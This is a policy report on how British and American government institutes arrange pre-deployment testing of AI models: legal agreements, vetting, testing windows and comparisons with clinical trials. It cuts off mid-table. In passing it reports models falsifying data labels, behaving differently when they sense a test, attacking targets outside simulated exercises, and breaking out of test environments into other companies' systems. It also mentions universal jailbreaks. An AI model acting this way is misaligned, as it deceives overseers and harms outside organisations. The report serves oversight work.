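# Standing access agreements and pre-cleared staff in government AI testing

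## What must happen before a government can test an unreleased model

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it. In the United Kingdom and the United States, a government institute does this. Its specialists spend days or weeks finding out what a new model could do in the wrong hands, such as help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network. Before they can start, the institute and the developer have to agree legal terms, approve the site and the computers, clear the testers, obtain permission for the particular model, and connect the testers to it. These five steps make up the setup time, which is the time between a request to test a model and the first usable test run.

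### Two institutes, five names

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team formed earlier in 2023. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report, traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the pace of development surprised even them. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, says Sunak announced the institute on 26 October. The government launched it a week later at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

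The American institute dates from the same summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards (U.S. Department of Commerce, *At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023).

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose leaders agreed at Bletchley that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. This was a shared intention, and nothing in the statement obliged a company to hand over any given model. Companies nevertheless began to share them. Britain's AI Security Institute said in its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) that it had tested one frontier model before deployment. It had also just signed a memorandum with its American counterpart to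 test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to its *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

Both bodies have since changed their names. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse, though the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, maintained that the institute's work would not change. In June 2025 the American body dropped "Safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

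The second American change looks mostly cosmetic. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI". In both versions, the centre is the industry's main point of contact in government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. From here on, "the US institute" and "the UK institute" refer to the two bodies.

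The UK and US institutes are very unequal. The UK institute had about 100 staff in May 2026. The US institute runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It has no permanent leader, and two former officials said that an informal reporting line to the White House had recently opened. The story adds that the US institute has stopped publishing its research. That seems too strong, because NIST still lists new guidance under the CAISI name, including a draft open for comment until February 2027.

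### Access by consent

Neither institute can require a developer to hand over a model. When the British government set up its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the body was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as still dependent on the goodwill of the leading developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a statutory power of access as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy and notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

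The American arrangement is also voluntary. MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 the US institute had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

An institute without legal power cannot set a date by which a company must provide access, as a regulator with that power could. It has to fit its preparations to the developer's timetable, and the developer can withdraw at any step if the demands become a nuisance. The institute therefore has a strong interest in asking for as little as possible, as late as possible, from people who are busy preparing a release.

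### Why test early, and why developers are careful

Testing a model before release leaves time to act on the results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hoped the tests would give governments early warning. Developers benefit more immediately, because testers who break through a model's safeguards can tell the company how they did it, and the company can fix the weakness before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Governments can also test for things that companies cannot, because some of the relevant knowledge about weapons and attackers is secret. But the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science is too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The paper predates the institute's change of name in 2025, so it describes early practice.

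A developer has good reasons to guard an unreleased model. Its abilities and release date are commercial secrets, and testing adds another risk because testers collect methods for getting harmful help from the model. The UK institute also asks for a "Helpful Only" model alongside the one meant for release. This is a reduced-safeguard version, with refusals or filters weakened or removed so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. A leak of that version could do far more harm than a leak of the finished product. The institute acknowledged that evaluators' work might lead to systems more dangerous than the ones they received.

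Most of the setup steps exist to answer these worries.

### From request to first run

*Early lessons* describes many parts of the process but does not put them in a single sequence. The rough sequence below, for an institute that asks to test a developer's model near release, is based on which parts depend on others.

Lawyers and policy staff from the government and the developer must negotiate and sign an agreement on what the testers may do with the model, who sees the results and what stays confidential. Some of these terms are contentious. The UK institute wants developers to promise not to log its tests, because the logs would reveal the questions. Developers need to know enough about the tests to trust the results and fix what the testers find. The institute said it still had to work out with companies how much to share. Until the two sides sign, the developer's engineers have no authority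 to hand anything over, and the institute's security staff do not know exactly what they must protect.

**Site and systems.** The institute's security staff, with help from information-security experts elsewhere in government, harden the machines that testers use and commission regular penetration tests, in which friendly attackers try to break in. The UK institute adds its own measures to the government's ordinary rules for commercially sensitive information. The system is not connected until someone with the authority to do so approves it to hold the material.

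Managers decide who needs to see what. The UK institute divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members and access only to what its role requires. Some testers may also need a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check and which allows a person to see classified material up to a given level. This step produces a list of people the developer's engineers may give access to.

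**Permission for this model.** An institute with a general agreement to cooperate still needs approval to test a particular model and a date for access. The developer's leadership decides both, and other governments may have a say. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK institute until an American review had taken place. By mid-October it had withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In between, a British team with signed terms, an approved system and cleared staff could still have had nothing to test. The US government also has a separate procedure for models with strong cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409, which the Federation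 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines.

Engineers on both sides then connect the testers' software to the model. The developer creates accounts and keys and provides access to the right versions of the model. The UK institute also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow task), and to talk with the company's own evaluators before and during testing. The testers then send a first batch of questions. If a filter left on by mistake blocks half the answers, or the connection fails under load, the run is unusable and setup must continue.

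Most of these steps can happen at the same time. Lawyers can negotiate the contract while security staff work on the machines and vetting officers check the testers. Only connection has to wait for all the others. The total time therefore depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If vetting takes three months, finishing the contract in one week instead of six doesn't make the first run happen any sooner.

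### Where setup ends and testing begins

The UK institute's early testing scheme had three tiers, which it presented as an ideal it was working towards. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A fuller round with some manual work would take one to two weeks, and the most intensive work, with experts probing the model at length, could take several weeks. Individual findings can come much faster. In 2026 the institute's red team, the staff who attack a model's safeguards, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

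The testing window is the period a developer allows outside testers between first access and the planned release. Most setup happens before the window opens, though a faulty connection can use up days after access has formally begun. Late agreement on terms has a larger effect, because if the release date holds, access starts later and testers have less time.

The UK institute prepared as much of its testing as it could in advance. Its researchers designed, reviewed and approved their experiments before they began to connect a model, and drafted the report of results with gaps for the findings. The final prompts and tool settings depend on how the particular model behaves, so the researchers wrote a procedure for choosing them and waited until they had access to make the choice.

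The same division runs through the setup steps, and the UK institute's code names show it in miniature. The institute gives each major AI company one code name and each pre-deployment exercise another. Staff choose the first once and can use it for years, while every new exercise needs a new one. Some work fits neither description. Penetration tests come round regularly, whether or not a new model is on its way. A first attempt at sorting the steps might look like this:

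| Step | Possible before the model exists | Has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Confidentiality, publication, logging | Dates, versions, named testers |
| Site and systems | Hardened machines, penetration tests, approval | Extra protection for an unusually capable model |
| People | Background checks, role-based lists | Choice of the team for this exercise |
| Permission | Named contacts, an agreed procedure | The decision itself |
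| Connection | Test software, a tried network route | Keys, model versions, first run |

The central question is which of these steps an institute and a developer can complete before the model exists, so that little is left to do when it arrives. Agreeing terms, preparing a site and clearing staff look feasible in advance, since none of them requires the model. Permission looks hardest to settle early because it concerns the particular model to be tested.

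Even the promising steps may have to be repeated. The UK institute matches its security measures to what a model might be able to do, so an approval that covered last year's models will save time on a new one only if the new model is no more dangerous than the approval assumed. The models that governments most want to test early are also the most likely to exceed that level of danger.

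## How much time testers have had, and what is known about setup delay

Whether standing arrangements are worth the trouble depends on how long the testing window is and how much setup delays or shortens it. Developers and institutes have released only a little information about the windows, and setup time must mostly be inferred.

### The quarrel of 2024

In spring 2024, some months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let the UK institute test them. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without testing by the institute. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with the institute on how governments might do such tests, and called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

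Meta objected to the number of governments involved. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Developers also wanted to know how long the British tests would take, which could affect release dates.

Clark had trouble with the practical side of testing, and Clegg objected to repeating the same preparations for each country, so much of the dispute was about setup. Neither man rejected testing outright. The setup problem eased fairly quickly, at least for the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested one model before deployment by May 2024. In its early-lessons paper, the institute already reported "several" such tests, and it acknowledged that evaluators often work under time pressure when release is close. Its testing tiers gave developers at least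 a rough idea of how long testing would take.

The joint tests of late 2024 partly addressed Clegg's complaint, because a developer could deal with two governments in one exercise. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. The overview in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says the testers had access for a "limited period" before release, which could mean days or weeks.

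### The windows on record

Developers and institutes seldom publish the day on which access began, so the table below gives how long access lasted where someone has stated it, and the closest available description where no one has. The 2025 figures were collected for *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what developers let outside testers see and for how long. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

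| Model | Release | Who tested | Window, and remarks on its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | UK and US institutes, jointly | "Limited period" before release |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | UK and US institutes, jointly | Some time before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo Research | One week or less |
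| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026, without a public release | UK institute | Findings out six days after the announcement |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | UK institute | Tested before release, but testers could not check the final safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK institute | Tested before release, with follow-up experiments unfinished |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days, which Apollo considered limited |

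This sample is small, since the US institute lists several times as many evaluations in its own tally. It may also over-represent short testing windows, because testers who felt rushed have more reason to mention how long they had than testers with time to spare.

A testing window also applies to only one tester and one set of tests, so a single figure for a whole model can mislead. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the work of the UK institute and Apollo in its chapter on alignment, which is about whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Someone testing whether the same model could help with biological weapons may have had more or less time.

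### What fits into a week

Charnock and colleagues describe time frames that run from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days.

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a report of a case at the bottom of that range, in which the UK institute got no access to the model before its launch in September 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that access could also be withheld for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

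The 20 days come from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign. The Code treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had much less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues give one week in their main text and less than a week in a footnote about the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private lab that tests models for deception and sabotage. Both are at most about a quarter of the Code's period.

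The UK institute estimates that a week is enough to run its automated tests but leaves little time for anything deeper.

Charnock and colleagues similarly write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, using existing prompts and public tests. Evaluators usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, or rerun failed tests. Setup matters most for reruns. If a faulty connection spoils the first day's run, the team loses a fifth of a five-day window, but only a twentieth of the Code's 20 days.

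Weaker evidence suggests that OpenAI's testing windows shrank too. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, quotes the Financial Times as reporting that the company gave testers "just a few days" for evaluations, down from weeks or months. The page compares more than six months for GPT-4 in 2023 with less than a week for o3 in 2025, and calculates a cut of over 95 per cent. That percentage deserves little weight because the GPT-4 figure comes from OpenAI's system card, the o3 figure comes from the newspaper's sources, and the two may not cover the same kind of work.

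Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the testers, and the release may slip. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change considerably in its last 20 business days before release, so testers who start early may end up with careful results about a version that nobody will use. The paper also assumes that the number of testers stays the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. A bigger team could fit some of those extra hours into a single week, but it still couldn't test a fix until the developer had made one.

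The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that are similar enough to the one the developer will release. It regards what counts as "similar enough" as an open scientific question. Even if the results did not carry over perfectly, a proxy would let engineers find faults in their connection before the testing window for the release model opened.

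### Six days for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

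Six days is very quick for a government. The AI Security Institute may well have had its terms, machines and staff in place already, but it may also have had the model for weeks before anyone outside knew that it existed. The tests were also narrow. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers hacking, for which the institute had been building harder and harder tests since 2023. A team with finished tests and automatic scoring can produce results in days. It would be much harder to finish a study of whether novices make more progress towards a weapon with a model's help in that time.

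Of the three explanations, only good preparation would be evidence for permanent arrangements, and the report's date is not enough to distinguish it from the other two. The usual measure, the length of the testing window, doesn't help either, because the window ends at release and Anthropic did not release this model to the public.

The follow-up results are more promising as evidence. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in mid-May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

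Within about five weeks, the same institute reported on two versions of one Anthropic model. Presumably much of the first round's setup still held for the second. If the institute logged how long each version took to connect, the difference would directly measure the setup time saved on a repeat test. Publication dates can't be used to measure this, because they also depend on when Anthropic had the new version ready and how long the testers spent on it.

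### A last look at GPT-5.5

A testing period can be long enough to find a problem but end before testers can check the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the six-hour attack in which the UK institute's red team found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. However, the institute could not run the tests it needed to check the final version itself.

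Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He argues that an institute has limited power when it cannot verify a fix and the company it advises is free to ignore it. The case also bears on timing. Six hours of expert work was enough to find the vulnerability, but the institute had no working test of the finished safeguards between the repair and the launch.

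Those days are likely to be a developer's busiest. A second look then is realistic only if the testers' accounts and software still work from the first, since few companies will spend launch week rebuilding a connection. Transformer does not explain why the institute couldn't do the final tests. Time may have run out, in which case a longer window would have helped, or the connection or the version may have been faulty, which would be a setup failure.

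### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

The most precise figures on record concern Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI states that testing lasted three days. For two of those days, Apollo had high-throughput access to a version with a visible chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

Three days was enough time for Apollo to do a large number of runs. In one simulated research task, Apollo ran the model 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. In another 20,000 runs, with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, the model falsified none. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

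Despite the low rates, Apollo held that its results were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the testing window was limited and the model often knew it was being tested. The model's reasoning showed this awareness in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting and 51 per cent at the highest. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Automation had made the tests easy to run, but more throughput would not have supplied the people and time needed to interpret the results.

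The UK institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, though the card's section on the institute's alignment tests gives no dates. In a new, fully simulated test, the model works on a hard hacking exercise and finds that someone seems to have left internet access switched on. The model went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more plainly.

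Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually have no time to design a new test of this kind in a short access window. The institute therefore either had longer than Apollo or wrote the test before access began. The second is more likely, because the institute usually approves experiments before connecting a model. Its work still continued after the window, and when OpenAI published its card, the institute was running experiments to find out whether the model had attacked because it suspected that nothing was real.

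A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro in September that the institute had tested the model "only last week" before its public release. This suggests that testing took place close to the launch, but a press statement is weaker evidence of timing than a testing log.

The institute's publications are no better guide to when its access began. OpenAI summarised the alignment results on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) followed 25 days later, on 28 September. Results from a harder hacking test came out on 1 December, almost three months after the model's release, in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Working back from these dates to the start of access would give three different answers for one model. The same caution applies to the six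 days for Mythos.

### How much of this was setup

None of these figures measures setup time. A developer that announces a one-week window might count from the day it created the testers' accounts or from the first run that worked. Either way, the count excludes the preceding weeks of negotiation, security checks and vetting.

Apollo's three days of access come closest to a measurement of setup delay. On one of those days, the testers lacked fast access to a version with visible reasoning. OpenAI does not explain the gap, which may have been a fault, a late delivery or planned. Setup problems could have taken up at most about a day, or a third of the window, unless they also disrupted the other two days. The length of the window does not indicate how long Apollo and OpenAI had spent on contracts and accounts beforehand.

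Four private red-teaming companies also tried to break GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, but the evidence from their work doesn't include numbers. OpenAI describes its relationships with them as longstanding, and says that working together across several launches helps testers learn its policies and safeguard systems and refine their attacks. That supports the idea that testers start a second test in a better position than the first. But it is more about what testers know than how quickly they get access, and OpenAI has an interest in making its testing programme look good.

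Charnock and colleagues note that a developer needs skilled staff to give outsiders secure access, and may not have them or may need them elsewhere. They recommend a dedicated liaison to coordinate each evaluation, and common standards to shorten negotiations over terms. These recommendations make sense only if coordination and negotiation now take noticeable time, though the paper does not estimate how much. They also acknowledge that some recent evaluations have had longer time frames, and cite work by METR, an American evaluator, as an example.

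Five dates for each test would show how long setup takes: when the institute asked for the model, when both sides had signed, when the site received approval, when the testers received their accounts, and when the first usable run finished. Institutes and developers must already have most of these dates in their emails. An institute could publish the average intervals between them once a year without naming models or revealing release plans.

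## Standing legal agreements between institutes and developers

Developers usually show unreleased models to outsiders under bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing*. If lawyers wrote a new contract for every model, they would argue over the same clauses several times a year. A standing agreement sets the terms of access once for all later models, until either party ends or renegotiates it. A schedule of a page or two for each model can then add details such as dates, versions and named testers.

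### What binds and what doesn't

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. It normally creates no duty that a court would enforce, so a government and a company can sign one quickly, without settling who pays if something goes wrong. But a memorandum can include a binding clause, most often on confidentiality, if the wording makes that clear.

A non-disclosure agreement is binding, but it does not require the developer to share anything with testers, including the model itself. It sets only what the recipient must keep secret, for how long, and whom the recipient may tell.

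American agencies can also use a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which Congress created in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with companies. Both sides may contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but only the company may contribute money. A CRADA is a binding contract that settles in advance who may own or license any inventions. The law also lets the laboratory withhold commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years. NIST, as a federal laboratory, can sign CRADAs, though they seem better suited to long joint research than to a week of testing that is unlikely to produce a patent. Some of the Energy Department's national laboratories use an "umbrella" version, in which a company accepts the general terms once and each new project adds only a statement of work.

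### The American agreements

The US institute's first agreements were separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce their risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

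NIST's announcement only summarises the memoranda and leaves out details such as how they deal with liability and the right to publish. According to the announcement, they covered future models that nobody had yet named, which made them standing agreements in substance. They were already in place when the two institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year.

The phrase "major new models" leaves a gap because someone has to decide which models are major. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. A developer could call its next release an update and withhold it from the testers without breaking its commitment.

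The memoranda stayed in their original form for less than two years. MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 the institute had renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The changes probably followed the institute's own shift towards cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The institute signed three more agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, they cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, and targeted research on capabilities and security. Developers "may" also provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. This establishes in advance that requests for such models are legitimate, which could prevent a dispute later, but the developer still decides whether to grant a request for a particular model.

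By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month counting from August 2024. It did nearly all of them while it had announced agreements with only two developers. Some will have needed no contract, because anyone can test a model that is already public. But if half each needed a new contract that took a month to negotiate, the institute's lawyers would have been negotiating access contracts for the whole period.

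The arrangements also survived changes that might have ended an informal understanding. Elizabeth Kelly was director when the institute signed the first memoranda, and Chris Fall had just taken the post when it announced the new agreements. In the interim, a new administration took office and the institute got a new name. Officials had to renegotiate, but they could start from an existing text and already had a contact at each company.

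### The British memoranda

The British government has published memoranda with some of the same companies, but they are not mainly about access to models. The first, with Anthropic, was announced in February 2025, on the day the government renamed the UK institute, and is mostly about using AI in public services. A second, with OpenAI, followed in July 2025. It covers public services, data centres, and plans for the company and the institute to share more technical information. Both are voluntary statements of intent, and neither sets out how the institute will receive a particular model before release.

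Google DeepMind's research memorandum with the institute, announced in December 2025, comes closer. It provides for sharing the company's models, data and ideas for joint safety research, but does not commit the company to submit each new model for testing.

The working terms of access are presumably in separate, unpublished agreements. The institute had tested models from several developers before any of these memoranda existed, and its detailed requests to them, such as the one about logging, would need written answers. The published memoranda didn't secure access by themselves, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both already signed one when the White House asked them in September 2026 to hold back new models.

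The American memoranda of 2024 are better evidence of a standing access agreement than the British ones, at least on the published record. A British equivalent would need a sentence like NIST's about receiving major new models before release. It would also need to define "major", perhaps as any model that the developer puts through its full safety tests.

### Which terms depend on the model

A clause belongs in the standing agreement if its wording would be the same for a model that doesn't exist yet. Most clauses contain some wording that would stay the same and some that would change with the model.

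Lawyers can settle almost all the confidentiality terms before seeing the model, including what is secret, for how long and who may know. The main difficulty is that both institutes are public bodies. Journalists and campaigners can request their records under freedom-of-information laws, which a contract cannot override, although both countries exempt some commercial secrets. *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)* describes a similar problem in American medical research. Arizona's law made all records of its state universities public, so the network had to negotiate special wording to keep its studies confidential.

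Courts can also force disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside AI companies, cites a federal court's order that Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. The paper suggests requiring the evaluator to tell the developer about any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. These terms don't depend on which model is being tested, so the parties need to agree on them only once.

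**Ownership.** The institute would naturally keep ownership of its tests, and the developer of its model. Ownership of the results is harder to assign, since both sides need to use them. A standing agreement can let the institute compare them with later results and let the developer use them to fix the model. It can also forbid the developer to train on the test questions, because that training would make the next model's scores worthless. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that tests models for biosecurity risks, already has a rule like this. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares scores on these with scores on shared tasks to detect leaks.

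Both sides worry about transcripts, the records of what testers asked and what the model answered. The ban on logging that the UK institute wants would cover only the developer's copies. The institute's copies may also contain dangerous answers, especially when the model's safeguards were off. The standing agreement can set a normal period for keeping transcripts and a rule for deleting them. Deleting everything when a test ends would be a mistake, because researchers sometimes need old transcripts to learn why a newer model behaves differently. The UK institute's work on GPT-6 Astra was also unfinished when OpenAI released the model, so the agreement should allow the schedule for a particular model to set a longer retention period.

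Liability has become a much more practical concern. In July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues list further cases at Anthropic and Meta, in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A government institute that runs hacking tests could have the same kind of accident. The standing agreement can divide the costs between the institute and the developer, but it can't stop the attacked organisation from suing either of them.

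Testers need protection from the developer, too. Charnock and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. How much this protects testers depends on how the agreement defines that scope. General wording can cover methods that testers use on every model, such as trying to bypass safeguards, but a new kind of test, such as letting a model control laboratory equipment, may need to be listed in the agreement's schedule.

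A standing agreement can give the institute a right to publish, give the developer a fixed number of days to correct errors, and list the permitted grounds for redaction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a list for the outside reviewers his company has promised to host. It would allow redaction of security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive material and other people's confidential information, but not of findings that are merely unfavourable. The schedule then needs only a publication date, which usually depends on the launch.

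The right to publish has to cover more than a score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risk it addresses and which contexts the results apply to. A developer's lawyer might agree to the publication of a score but object to the explanation needed to interpret it.

Dangerous findings need a separate clause because they must quickly reach specific people rather than the public. If testers find a way past a model's safeguards, the developer needs the details within hours. Other government departments may need them too, as may rival companies if the same method works on their models. A confidentiality clause that doesn't allow for this could prevent the institute from warning any of them. The standing agreement can specify who receives such a warning and how soon, and the schedule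 should list the people on duty during launch week.

Each party will want to be able to end the agreement. The agreement can require notice and list the duties that continue afterwards, such as keeping secrets and deleting files. It should also cover tests already under way, because otherwise a developer that disliked the early results could end the whole agreement to stop one report.

| Term | Standing agreement | Per-model schedule |
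|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models count, and how testers request more access | Versions, including any with reduced safeguards |
| Confidentiality | What is secret and for how long; notice of demands for records | Facts that stay secret only until release |
| Ownership | Rights to tests, results and inventions; ban on training on the tests | Anything the two sides build together for this model |
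| Transcripts | Logging, normal retention period, deletion | Longer retention for unfinished experiments |
| Liability | Division of costs, protection for good-faith testing | Unusual tests that could harm others |
| Publication | Right to publish, grounds for redaction, days for review | Publication date |
| Dangerous findings | Who must hear, and how soon | Names and contact details for launch week |
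| Termination | Notice, tests under way, duties that continue | Normally nothing |
| Dates and people | How to extend a test or replace a tester | Start, end, named testers |

The last row matters because dates often change. Two private evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident, but their questions about the data led to two more visits and a total of six days. If the standing agreement says how to extend a test, two managers can do it by email.

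Sorting the terms in this way leaves little for the schedule, and both sides have to keep it short. A lawyer who dislikes a standing clause will be tempted to amend it through the schedule, and after a few models the schedule may be as long as the contract it replaced. The standing agreement can guard against this by stating that its terms override the schedule unless a senior person on each side signs an exception.

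### AEF-1

An institute and a developer without an agreement could start from a published standard. AEF-1, issued in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally should have access to its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

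SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard. It asks for model versions as close as possible to the one users will get, and for versions without safety filters. In its reports, it states which versions it had, for how long, and whether that was enough. It accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

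Much of this could go into a contract with little change. A government lawyer who proposes AEF-1's rule on redaction can point out that other evaluators already work under it. The developer's lawyer may have already approved the same rule for a private tester, and would then not need to research it again. According to Brundage and colleagues, standard terms of engagement also make it harder for a company to shop around for the most accommodating auditor.

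AEF-1 is a standard for evaluations, and the main headings under which SecureBio describes it include nothing on liability or termination. It also assumes that the evaluator already has enough access for someone to judge the evaluation, as Adan and colleagues point out, so it can shorten negotiations only with a developer that has already decided to let testers in. Whether it would do so in practice is still a guess, based mainly on experience with shared contracts in medicine, where negotiation times have been measured.

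### What clinical trials show

A drug company that wants to run a trial in twenty hospitals needs a contract with each of them. Like model-testing agreements, these contracts cover confidentiality, publication, liability and ownership, and the same companies and hospitals deal with each other repeatedly. The industry has tried two ways to avoid repeated negotiation. A master agreement sets terms for all future trials between one company and one hospital. A template is a contract that many organisations accept in advance, so that any two of them can sign it without negotiating.

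The best-known comparison of negotiation times with and without a master agreement is *A collaborative, academic approach to optimizing the national clinical research infrastructure* (Bernard, Harris and colleagues, 2018). It reports that negotiating terms, excluding budgets and ethical review, took 55 days on average and that a master agreement could cut this to 22. UIDP, an association of universities and companies that helped to write a template, gives figures of 103 days without a master agreement and 73 with one, from a 2010 study of contracts at medical research centres funded by the US government.

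The reported time savings in Canada are larger. In Clinical Trials Ontario's *More Than a Contract*, a director at University Health Network, a hospital group, says that a traditional negotiation takes 90 to 130 days, while legal review under the province's standard agreement takes about five. The drug company Bayer reports a cut from weeks to days.

| Source | Arrangement | Without it | With it | What the time covers |
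|---|---|---|---|---|
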